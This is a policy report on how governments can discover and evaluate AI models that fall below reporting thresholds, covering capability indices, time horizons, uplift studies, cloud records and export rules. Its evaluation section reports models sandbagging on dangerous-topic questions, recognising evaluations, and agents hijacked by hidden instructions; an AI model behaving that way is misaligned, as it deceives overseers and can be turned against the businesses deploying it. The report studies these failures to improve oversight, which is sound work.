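Lowering the threshold would help for a while. A threshold of 10^24 would cover DeepSeek-V3 today, but if the compute needed to match that model falls threefold each year, a developer could do so with less than 10^24 in a little over a year. A threshold of zero would require a report on each of the more than a million models on Hugging Face, and officials would still not know which ones to test.

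## How can outsiders measure what an unreported model can do?

An evaluator can learn a good deal about a model without its developer's help by giving the model tasks and scoring the results. When a developer has filed no report, these results may be the only evidence a government gets. The main methods differ in what they measure, what they cost and how much access they need. Most are more likely to understate a model's abilities than overstate them.

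### Combined benchmark scores

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A single benchmark separates models only over a limited range, because weak models all score near zero and strong ones near 100 percent. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) covers a wider range by combining 41 benchmarks into one scale. Epoch AI works out how hard each benchmark is by comparing the scores of models tested on several of them, much as a teacher could compare two exams using the scores of students who took both.

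The method comes from item response theory, which researchers developed for educational testing. For any model and benchmark,

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. A model should score 50 percent when C equals D. The slope determines how quickly the expected score rises as capability passes that point. Epoch AI illustrates this with two benchmarks of equal difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes.

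| | WeirdML (slope 0.08) | ARC-AGI (slope 0.21) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected score at ECI 140 | 39% | 25% |
| Expected score at ECI 145 | 49% | 48% |
| Expected score at ECI 150 | 59% | 72% |
| ECI points needed to go from 20% to 80% | about 35 | about 13 |

To place a new model, an evaluator can turn the formula round:

C = D + ln(p / (1 − p)) / α

where p is the score. Suppose an unreported model gets 72 percent on ARC-AGI. Its estimated capability is 145.4 + 0.944 / 0.21, or about 150. If it also gets 59 percent on WeirdML, the second estimate is about 150 too. A lucky run that added five percentage points to each score would raise the ARC-AGI estimate by 1.3 points and the WeirdML estimate by 2.6, so the steeper benchmark is the more precise one for models near its difficulty.

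Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope at once, and gives each model a 90 percent interval. It fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation uses only benchmark scores, not training compute, release date or developer, so it is well suited to a model whose developer has not published such details.

The index is less useful for small models than for large ones. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores fall between 10 and 90 percent, and a small model may score below 10 percent on most hard benchmarks. Epoch AI staff also say, in a discussion under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, that they prioritize frontier models, so coverage of smaller ones is less complete.

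A single number also hides specialised skill. *A four-axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* replaces the single scale with four, each for a different kind of ability, partly because some benchmarks are trivial for people and hard for AI models. It cites Epoch AI's own finding that models' scores vary along more than one dimension. A model that was mediocre at everything except designing viruses would have a mediocre ECI, so a government that used only the index to choose models for closer testing would miss it.

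Anthropic uses a private version of the index. According to *Epoch AI*, a page of notes on the organisation, this version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks. Most of the benchmarks are internal, and few results link them to the public ones, so the scores Anthropic publishes for its own and OpenAI's models are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's.

### Time horizons

METR, one of the organisations that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, measures models by the length of task they can complete. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* describes three steps:

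1. Researchers record how long human experts take to complete each task.
2. They run the model on the same tasks and estimate how its chance of success falls as the human time rises.
3. They find the human time at which that chance is 50 percent. This is the model's time horizon.

The usual curve for the second step is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where P is the chance of success, t is the human time, h is the time horizon and β sets how sharply success falls off. A 50 percent success rate is poor for most practical work, so METR also calculates a horizon for 80 percent. If β is 1, that horizon is a quarter of the other one. A model with a 50 percent horizon of 27 hours would then be 80 percent reliable on tasks that take people a little under seven hours.

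By early 2026, METR's tasks were too short to measure the best models well. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) says that the tasks behind the original calculation mostly took people eight hours or less. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The human completion times for many of the longest tasks were also guessed rather than measured.

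METR therefore added longer and more open-ended tasks. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, and that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. The best horizon in March 2025 was about an hour. Models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR had tested on coding and optimisation.

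Models did worse on tasks where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, but its staff found none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The growth rate of time horizons is more trustworthy than the horizon of any one model. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reran the analysis allowing for errors in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47 percent, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis did not test whether METR gave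 its harder tasks to more skilled people, which could make the doubling time wrong too.

Multiplying the time a task takes humans by a given factor does not always add the same amount of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly rose between tasks that take humans about 2 minutes and those that take about 30. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, so a small model with a horizon of a few minutes may need only a modest improvement to reach half an hour.

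### Tests of dangerous skills

General measures help to decide which models deserve attention, but a government usually wants to know whether a model can help with a particular kind of harm. In the simplest and least realistic computer security tests, the model answers questions about known weaknesses. Next come capture-the-flag exercises, in which it has to break into a small program and retrieve a hidden string of text to prove that it succeeded, and then exploit-development tests, in which it has to write a working attack for a known flaw. The most realistic tests use cyber ranges, such as those AISI used on Mythos and GPT-6 Astra, where the model has to combine many such steps across a whole network.

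A computer can score most of these tests automatically, so an evaluator can run them many times on many models. A program can check whether an attack on a server worked, but someone has to try a biological protocol in a laboratory to find out whether it works, and nobody should do that for a dangerous pathogen.

Evaluators rely heavily on written questions about laboratory practice. *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting et al., 2025) has 322 questions on practical virology problems, many with photographs. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 percent on questions chosen to match their specialities. OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent. The questions were meant to be hard to answer from a web search, so the result is good evidence that o3 had knowledge many experts lack, but weaker evidence that it could guide an untrained person through laboratory work.

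### Human uplift studies

An uplift study directly measures what an unreported model can do. Researchers randomly split volunteers into two groups, give one group the model and the other only the internet, and compare how well they do.

In January 2024, OpenAI published an early study of whether a model helps people plan biological threats, *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation*. It asked 50 people with doctorates in biology and 50 students to plan steps in making such a threat. On a ten-point scale for accuracy, experts with GPT-4 scored 0.88 points higher than experts without it, and students with GPT-4 scored 0.25 points higher than students without it. Neither difference was statistically significant. The participants did no laboratory work, so an accurate plan could still have failed in practice.

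In the summer of 2025, the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt tasks in a real laboratory that together resembled the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. *Measuring mid-2025 LLM-assistance on novice performance in biology* (2026) reports the results. Four of the 77 people with access to language models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 who had only the internet. The model group did better on four of the five individual tasks, including cell culture, where 69 percent succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the internet group. In a later statistical analysis, the estimated improvement on a typical task was about 1.4-fold, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

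That interval runs from a moderate hindrance to a large benefit. With only nine completions in total, the trial was too small to reliably detect even a doubling of the success rate. It does show that models that beat virologists on written questions did not give beginners an obvious advantage at the bench, at least with the models of mid-2025. The companies released stronger models during the months it took to run and publish the study. A government could afford a few such trials a year, but not one for every new model on a download site.

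### Government tests of DeepSeek and Kimi

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published its *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* on 30 September 2025. It covered R1, an updated version called R1-0528, and V3.1, which had come out the previous month. DeepSeek made V3.1 by continuing to train V3's base model on about 840 billion more tokens, which adds about

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (0.84 × 10^12) ≈ 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP

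to V3's total of 3.3 × 10^24. Unless DeepSeek used an extraordinary amount of reinforcement learning, V3.1 was well below the EU's main threshold, so this was a government evaluation of a below-threshold model in all but name.

CAISI did not need DeepSeek's cooperation to test its models, because it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers. It compared the models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and open-weight gpt-oss, and with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The 19 benchmarks included public ones and private ones that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

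The best American model beat V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and computer security, where the best American model solved over 20 percent more tasks than the best DeepSeek model. One of the American models reached similar performance at 35 percent lower cost on average.

CAISI then tested how easily people could misuse the models. When it used a common method of bypassing safeguards, R1-0528 complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models. CAISI also hid malicious instructions in material the models read while working as agents. Agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely as the American frontier models to follow those instructions.

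Those two results concern different dangers. The hijacking test matters to any business that builds an agent on DeepSeek's weights, because an attacker could turn the agent against the business. The 94 percent figure is less useful for judging the risk from criminals, who can remove an open-weight model's safeguards anyway.

CAISI's comparison with the best American models shows who is ahead, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented it as proof that American AI dominates. But a comparison with skilled people, or with the tools criminals already had, would be more useful for judging danger. An evaluator that runs every model in the same agent software may also underestimate what models trained to use different tools can do.

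CAISI and AISI jointly assessed a later model, Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on 23 July 2026, six days after Moonshot promoted K3 at a conference in Shanghai. One of its tests, ExploitBench, measures how often a model can develop a complete attack from a given software flaw. Shen (2026), in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent overall, while the top American models averaged 76.2 percent.

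The speed of the assessment is encouraging, since a government that takes six months to test an open-weight model will learn what the model can do after everyone else. But the assessment did not name the American models, so outsiders cannot repeat the comparison. K3 scored less than half the American average, but an organisation whose software has one of the flaws K3 can exploit is still at risk.

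### Pretraining loss

A language model predicts text one token at a time, giving a probability to each possible next token. Its loss on a piece of text is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A better predictor has a lower loss. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss, and it can be read as the number of equally likely options the model is choosing between. Loss on text that the model never saw in training indicates how much the model has learned about text in general.

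In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) proposes common limits between companies based on a model's loss on unseen text. He argues that most AI techniques harness an intelligence that comes from learning to predict, or equivalently to compress, a huge body of text. OpenAI published this loss for 13 of its own models, using text from its own codebase. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, roughly seven times as fast.

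Pachocki expects further transformative abilities when loss on this text falls to about 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be. A loss of 0.69 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2, so the model would be roughly as uncertain at each step as someone guessing a coin toss. GPT-4o's loss of about 0.90 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.5.

Kaplan used OpenAI's figures to argue against the proposal. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have nearly identical losses, between 0.902 and 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's index. The difference in scores comes from reinforcement learning, and Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's abilities but no upper bound. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) similarly observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 hardly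 differ in loss, although they came out almost three years apart.

Loss figures from different developers are also hard to compare, because they divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total loss of 180, but one splits it into 200 tokens and the other into 300. Their losses per token are 0.9 and 0.6, so the second looks much better. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, warns that this effect would make Anthropic's models look better than OpenAI's, because Anthropic's use many more tokens per word. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens solves that problem. The choice of text still matters, since a model trained mostly on code will predict OpenAI's codebase better than it predicts novels.

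A developer could also manipulate its model's measured loss. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) imagine a very capable model that gives the letter Z a probability of zero, so its loss on any text containing a Z is infinite. An auditor would notice that at once, but a developer could find subtler methods, such as training on data that worsen the model's predictions in a way that is hard to undo. To detect these, auditors would have to read the training code and data, and perhaps retrain the model briefly to see whether its loss recovers. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fairly easily create a shared text for comparing companies, and they support loss limits as one part of a broader scheme.

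Loss could also be useful for screening unreported models. It takes little compute to measure and, unlike a benchmark, doesn't depend on someone having thought of the right task. An unexpectedly low loss in a small model would suggest unusually good training methods or data, or far more compute than its developer has disclosed. An ordinary loss would prove little, for the reason Kaplan gives. The evaluator would need the weights of the *base* model (the version before post-training), and some developers release only the post-trained version.

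### What each measure requires

| Measure | Least access required | What more access adds |
|---|---|---|
| Combined benchmark score | An interface for sending questions | Weights keep private questions from reaching the developer |
| Time horizon | An interface through which the model can use tools | The developer's best agent software |
| Dangerous-skill test | An interface | Weights allow testers to remove refusals and train the model further |
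| Human uplift study | An interface for each volunteer | A version without safeguards |
| Pretraining loss | Weights of the base model | The developer can confirm which text the model has seen |
| Effect of AI on the developer's own research | The developer's records and staff | None |

When an evaluator can use a model only through the company's interface, the company can add filters, close the account or replace the model without notice, and it can keep a copy of every question. Someone who has downloaded the weights avoids these problems but needs suitable hardware. At one byte each, DeepSeek-V3.1's parameters take up 671 gigabytes, slightly more than eight 80-gigabyte chips can hold. Hardware on that scale is cheap for a government but expensive for most university groups.

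Access to a model's weights also lets outsiders run a much tougher test. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how OpenAI fine-tuned its own gpt-oss model to be as dangerous as possible before releasing gpt-oss. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to improve the model at biological tasks and capture-the-flag exercises, and found that the result was still less capable in those fields than o3. OpenAI reported that training the larger gpt-oss model took 2.1 million hours on H100 chips. At the 50 percent utilisation in the European Commission's example, that is about 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP, below every main threshold. A government could run the same test on any downloadable model, but it would need staff who are good at training models as well as testing them.

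Without the developer's help, outsiders cannot measure some things, such as how much a model speeds up research inside the company that made it. METR was able to study this at Anthropic because the company gave it extensive access, and Newsroom America reports an estimate that AI might be doubling the pace of progress there. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to avoid helping other developers. Readers can see METR's conclusions and a table of what is missing, but have to take much of the reasoning on trust.

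### Testing in stages

Nobody can give every model a full examination, so an evaluator has to start with a cheap test and follow it with better ones. The following numbers are invented. Suppose that 10 of 10,000 models are dangerous, and that a quick automated test catches 90 percent of the dangerous ones but wrongly flags 5 percent of the rest. It flags

10 × 0.90 = 9 dangerous models and
9,990 × 0.05 ≈ 500 harmless ones.

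Fewer than 2 percent of the flagged models are dangerous, but the test has narrowed 10,000 candidates to about 509 while keeping nine of the ten dangerous ones.

Suppose next that a more careful test, with skilled testers and proper agent software, catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly flags only 1 percent of harmless ones. Of the 509 models, it flags about eight dangerous ones and five harmless ones. More than half of the flagged models are now dangerous, and 13 are few enough for experts to examine individually before anyone restricts anything.

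Testing in two stages also saves money. If the quick test costs $100 per model and the careful one $20,000, the two stages together cost about $11 million, compared with $200 million for giving all 10,000 models the careful test. An evaluator worried about missing dangerous models could make the quick test more sensitive. If it caught 99 percent of them but also flagged 20 percent of harmless models, the total cost would rise to about $41 million, and the two stages would find, on average, a little under one more dangerous model. The extra $30 million would probably be worth spending to find a model that could help someone start a pandemic, but not one that writes slightly better fraudulent emails.

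The calculation treats the two tests' errors as independent, which is optimistic because a model that refuses to answer questions about hacking may pass both. The second test should therefore use a different method from the first, such as using the weights to remove refusals.

Re-examining a random sample of cleared models is unlikely to show how many dangerous ones the quick test misses. In this example, the test misses one dangerous model among the roughly 9,500 it clears, so an evaluator who re-examined a hundred of those at random would have about a 1 percent chance of finding it. A better check would be to mix in models known to have the dangerous skill, including some trained to hide it, and count how many the test catches.

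### How the tests go wrong

Elicitation is the effort testers put into bringing out a model's full ability, through better prompts, tools, more attempts or further training. Too little of it makes a dangerous model look safe. *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a forum post about Anthropic's 2024 model, argued that testers with shallow access may miss abilities that users later bring out, because users have more time and better techniques. Google DeepMind, by contrast, had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

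Testers can get a better estimate of what a model can do by spending far more on each task than an ordinary user would and reporting how the results change with the budget. If a model solves 10 percent of the tasks on a $1 budget, 20 percent at $10 and 30 percent at $100, the tester has no reason to think that 30 percent is its limit. If the score stayed flat between $10 and $100, the tester would have more reason to think the model was near its limit.

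Developers train models on text from websites, which can include the questions and answers from public benchmarks. A model can then score well by remembering the answers. For *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), Zhang and colleagues wrote roughly 1,200 new problems to match a popular public set. Some models' accuracy was up to 8 percent lower on the new problems, while the leading models showed little sign of the effect. Leaked questions are therefore a particular problem when testing lesser-known models. They are also the only common error that makes a model look more capable than it is.

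Private questions prevent this, but they make the result harder for other researchers to check. They also do not stay private for long if the tester sends them to a company's interface.

**Saturated tests.** Small differences in score become unreliable when a model gets nearly every question right. Under the ECI formula, the difference between 50 and 52 percent on ARC-AGI corresponds to about 0.4 ECI points, while the difference between 97 and 99 percent corresponds to more than 5. At that level, one or two mislabelled questions could move a model's estimate by a quarter of the distance between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. AISI's Zero Energy range is already saturated, and only time and cost still separate the two OpenAI models that solved it. Scores near zero are also imprecise, so a test hard enough for the best models may be unable to rank small ones.

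Models can often recognise an evaluation, though this does not prove that they will behave differently during one. For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 transcripts from tests and real use and asked which were which. Given one transcript of each kind, the best model would rank them correctly 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people and 50 percent for guessing. Pachocki expects models to become more aware of evaluations as loss falls. *AI Sandbagging* (van der Weij and colleagues, 2024) showed that simple instructions could make GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while doing normally on everything else. A developer that wanted to avoid regulation could train a model to do the same.

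Access to a model's weights also helps outsiders detect sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models* (Tice et al., 2024) added small random changes to models' parameters. This usually makes a model perform worse, but sandbagging models sometimes improved because the noise disrupted whatever was suppressing their performance. Such an improvement is a promising warning sign, but a model that doesn't improve could still be sandbagging.

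Some unusual behaviour appears only on particular subjects. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warned in a joint report on Chinese AI that the models' behaviour and security can differ in ways that ordinary evaluations may not detect. The security company CrowdStrike reported a possible example in November 2025. DeepSeek's R1 wrote code with serious flaws in 19 percent of ordinary cases, but in 27 percent when the request said the software was for an industrial system in Tibet. CrowdStrike did not claim that anyone designed the model to do this, and it could be an accidental effect of training on political rules. A standard coding benchmark would not have found this difference, because none of its tasks mention Tibet.

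People find better ways to use a model after it has been tested, so evaluators should report each result with its date, the tools the model had and the budget per task. One test at release is probably enough for most models, but evaluators should retest widely used open-weight models whenever someone publishes a technique that makes similar models much better at a dangerous task. They can repeat a test in days if they have kept the weights and the original tasks, but if they tested through an interface, the company may already have withdrawn the model.

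## How can a government learn that such a model exists?

Someone has to find a model before anyone can test it, and a developer below a reporting threshold has no duty to announce its models. Finding a model takes much less information than testing it. To decide whether to ask for a test, an official needs only the model's name, the company that controls it and a rough idea of its size or purpose.

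The difficulty depends mostly on how the developer makes the model available.

- **Downloadable models** are the easiest to find, because their developers usually want strangers to use them.
- **Models offered only as a service** have a name, a price and customers, but outsiders cannot see their size. The company may even be selling someone else's open-weight model under its own brand.
- **Models used only inside a company** may leave no public trace. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face belonged to this group, and the public heard of it only because of the attack.

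An invented example makes the sources of information easier to compare. Company A trains a language model with 30 billion parameters on 28 trillion tokens, which takes

6 × (30 × 10^9) × (28 × 10^12) ≈ 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

Company A trains a model using half the compute of the EU's main threshold and a twentieth of the American one. Company B fine-tunes the model to find flaws in software, using 1 percent as much compute as A did. Company C runs B's version in a product that tests networks.

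### Model-sharing sites and papers

A government could write a program that checks Hugging Face and similar sites every day for new uploads. Hugging Face alone has more than a million models, so the program would have to filter them, most easily by size. Developers commonly store each parameter in two bytes, so A's model would take up about 60 gigabytes. The model's page may also name the base model, and the number of downloads shows roughly how popular A's model is.

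The tracker cannot tell from the files how many tokens the developer used. Training a 30-billion-parameter model on one trillion tokens takes 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training A took 28 times as much, but the files are the same size. The tracker has to look for the token count in a paper or announcement, or run a quick test to see whether the model is unusually good for its size.

Epoch AI's *Large-Scale AI Models* describes a wider search. Staff looked at the top scorers on leading benchmarks, followed announcements by prominent laboratories, read news in fifteen languages besides English, and scanned model-sharing sites, focusing on models with more than a billion parameters. That focus is sensible for chatbots but not for biology, where AlphaFold 2, for example, has fewer than 100 million parameters.

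This kind of monitoring is cheap, and few people could object to it, because the developers have already published the information. An uploader can evade it by giving a false name or not saying which base model was used. But fine-tuning usually changes the weights only slightly, so comparing them with those of known models would often reveal the origin.

### Public databases of models

Epoch AI also maintains what it describes as the largest public database of machine-learning models. It runs an automated web search every week, adds other models by hand, and generally lists major models within two weeks of release. When a developer does not publish a model's training compute, staff estimate it from the model's design and data or from the chips used and the training time.

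The documentation for Epoch AI's database counts 3,731 models, many with incomplete entries.

| Information | Models that have it | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 2,377 | 64% |
| Training compute | 1,429 | 38% |
| Number of chips used | 860 | 23% |
| Base model, if fine-tuned | 709 | 19% |
| Fine-tuning compute | 260 | 7% |

Training compute is missing for 62 percent of the models in the database. The database goes back to 1950, so this is a poor guide to how often compute is missing for large recent models. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) gives a better one. It had training compute for 44 of the 70 notable base models of 2023 and lacked it for the other 37 percent, even though these were among the best-known models of that year.

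The estimates that do exist are rough. Epoch AI labels each record by its likely error, and the table below applies those labels to a model estimated at 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

| Label | Accurate to within | Possible true value (FLOP) | Thresholds it might exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3-fold | 1.7 × 10^24 to 1.5 × 10^25 | EU |
| Likely | 10-fold | 5 × 10^23 to 5 × 10^25 | EU |
| Speculative | 30-fold | 1.7 × 10^23 to 1.5 × 10^26 | EU and American |

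Even if an estimate had the best label, officials could not tell from it whether A's model was above or below the EU's threshold. The documentation does not include the number of estimates with each label.

Epoch AI's database cannot include undisclosed models, and it covers small models less completely. In May 2025, Epoch AI knew of at least 324 models that had probably taken more than 10^23 FLOP to train, but only 156 met its criteria for a notable model, such as heavy use or many citations. Its forecasts of model numbers also count DeepSeek-V3 and R1 as one model, because R1 is a further-trained version of V3. That is reasonable for counting large training runs, but a government worried about surprises would want to know about R1 separately.

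Company accounts can provide some of the missing information. In January 2026, the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed their shares. Epoch AI compared this spending with the estimated cost of the companies' published models and found that final training runs accounted for less than half of it. A large amount of spending that published models don't explain is therefore normal and is not evidence of a hidden model.

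### Records held by cloud companies

Many developers rent chips from cloud companies, which often have a record of a training run months before the public hears of the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed that governments use these companies as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering.

A cloud company already knows which chips a customer rented and for how long, because it sends the bill. That is enough to calculate the most compute that the customer can have used on any one model. The same sum in reverse gives the number of chips that A would need. If Nvidia H100s run for 90 days at 34 percent of their peak speed, A needs

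5 × 10^24 / (989 × 10^12 × 0.34 × 90 × 86,400) ≈ 1,900 chips.

Heim and colleagues give a more cautious estimate of around 60,000 H100s for a 10^26 FLOP run under the same conditions, which would mean 3,000 for A.

The bill for rented chips does not show whether they trained one model or twenty, answered customers' questions, or simulated the weather. Cloud companies can often narrow this down from power use and traffic between machines, without reading the customer's code or data. Training a large model tends to keep all the chips steadily busy, with regular communication between them and little traffic to the internet.

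In one set of experiments, software trained on such signals was 95 percent accurate at identifying which of ten types of AI model a job was using. The data came from over 3,000 jobs on a computing cluster at MIT. Heim and colleagues warn that commercial clouds are more varied, and that even a 5 percent error rate may be too high if each mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. They suggest asking large customers to declare what they are doing, then following up when the signals don't match the declaration.

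Their proposal is aimed at frontier models, for which a cloud company would have only a few customers to check. A run of A's size is much harder to pick out. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI had computing power equal to 1.7 million H100s in 2025, or 10 to 15 percent of the world total. The five best-resourced developers together probably used less than half of the total. That leaves the equivalent of roughly 6 million H100s or more for everyone else, enough for about 3,000 simultaneous runs like A's. Most of those chips are used for other work, but a regulator that asked for a report on every customer of A's size would receive a long list.

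Company A could also split its run to stay off the list. Suppose cloud companies had to report any customer that used 10^24 FLOP, and A divided the work equally among six of them. If it used them one after another, each would see 1,900 chips busy for 15 days. Heim and colleagues recommend watching the rate of use as well as the total, which would catch this. If A used all six at once, each would see only about 320 chips, and the rate would look ordinary. The run would be less efficient, though, because chips in different data centres exchange data slowly.

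Heim and colleagues think splitting work among providers is impractical for the largest models, since a developer would need more than ten providers with enormous clusters. That reasoning does not apply to A, because far more companies can supply 320 chips. Cloud companies would have to compare their records to detect splitting, which could reveal customers' plans to competitors and might conflict with antitrust law.

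Some developers own their data centres or are close partners of the company that owns them. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties in these cases, but acknowledge that both sides would have a strong incentive to file false reports. Outside inspectors would have to check their records.

Limiting the rule to large customers reduces the privacy problem, because European data protection law mainly protects individuals, and hardly any individual rents 1,900 chips. Foreign companies have more reason to worry. In 2022, as Heim and colleagues note, the US government ordered Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts under a surveillance law, and Chinese law requires companies to help the country's intelligence services on request. Customers may move to another country's cloud if they think a safety report will reach the host government's intelligence services. A report limited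 to the customer's identity, chip count and dates would worry them less than one that described their work.

### Customer checks after Executive Order 14110

The United States nearly adopted a reporting rule for cloud companies, the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule*, published in January 2024. (KYC stands for "know your customer", the banking term for identity checks.) The rule would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and report certain training runs. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that the reporting duty applied when a company knew, or was aware of a high probability, that a foreign customer's transaction could result in a large AI model with capabilities useful for malicious hacking.

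The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), whose members include global cloud companies, accepted the rule's security aim but doubted its benefit and objected to its cost for small businesses and its effect on privacy. The rule was still a proposal when President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110, which was the basis for the training reports. The identity checks were based mainly on an older order, 13984, from the end of his first term, so a later administration could revive them more easily. Neither requirement would have covered American customers.

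The government has since gone further with companies that rent chips in third countries. On 19 November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put new export controls into force, which it says are meant to stop such companies from getting round limits on chip exports (BIS, 2026). From 2009 until then, the bureau had held that renting out computing power was not an export, as *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports on Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company suspected of renting computing power to Chinese firms.

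Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the details. A licence is now necessary for advanced chips if the supplier knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each value. An H100 scores

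989 × 16 ≈ 15,800,

so the limit is about 760 of them. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

If A were Chinese and rented 1,900 H100s in Singapore, it would need a licence, and American officials would learn from the application who was using the chips. But A could rent 750 chips in a data centre with no other such customers, avoid needing a licence, and still finish the same run in about seven and a half months. The rule does not require a report on the model itself, and it does not apply if A is from Europe, America or India.

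Chip sellers have records too. The new rule lets exporters sell to qualifying customers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand without a licence if the customer has its headquarters in the United States, but the exporters have to report those sales. These records show where large clusters are, but not necessarily who is using them, because the buyer may rent them to a different company every month.

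### Companies' own compute logs

Only a developer's internal records could reliably link a particular model to the chips that trained it. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log every hour of chip time. For research work, the log would record the person responsible, the type of chip, the dates, and the code and data. The company would then sort the work into categories, such as serving customers and improving capabilities, and publish each category's share of chip time, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check the published shares.

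Dean and Larsen designed this audit to verify whether companies are slowing down, and the published shares would be nearly useless for finding a model of A's size inside a large company. At 34 percent utilisation, 1.7 million H100s perform about 7 × 10^26 operations in two weeks, and a run of 5 × 10^24 would be less than 1 percent of that. Dean and Larsen think a stronger version of their audit could keep the error to about 6 percent, so the run would still be too small to detect.

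The log itself would be much more useful. An auditor could list every training job above, say, 10^23 FLOP and ask what happened to each model. This would cover models that a company uses only internally, including ones it distilled from a larger system. Companies would object that the full log exposes their research plans, and they'd be right, but a list of only each job's date, total compute and one-line purpose would reveal far less.

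Dean and Larsen admit that executives could lie, that staff could deceive their own leaders, and that a company could use outside chips or put work in the wrong category. They suggest putting the disclosure in a company's SB 53 framework at first and later in its financial reports, where false statements carry real liability. A company like A has no such framework because SB 53 does not cover it. Its cloud bill would be easier to check than a new logging system, which a small firm would struggle to build.

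### Whistleblowers

An employee can tell a government things that records of chip use would not show, such as a test result that alarmed the team. If a company uses a model only internally, an employee's report may be the only way a government learns what the model is for.

The whistleblower protections in California's SB 53 are narrow. They cover employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who runs the training cluster or a contractor who writes test questions might be the first to notice something odd, but probably does not qualify. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, criticises late amendments that reduced the number of people eligible and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted.

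Nobody at Company A would have this protection, because A has never trained a frontier model. California's general whistleblower law covers employees in any job, but it protects reports of illegal conduct, and A broke no law by not disclosing its model. The EU's whistleblower directive protects contractors and former staff as well as employees, but under the AI Act it likewise applies to reports of infringements.

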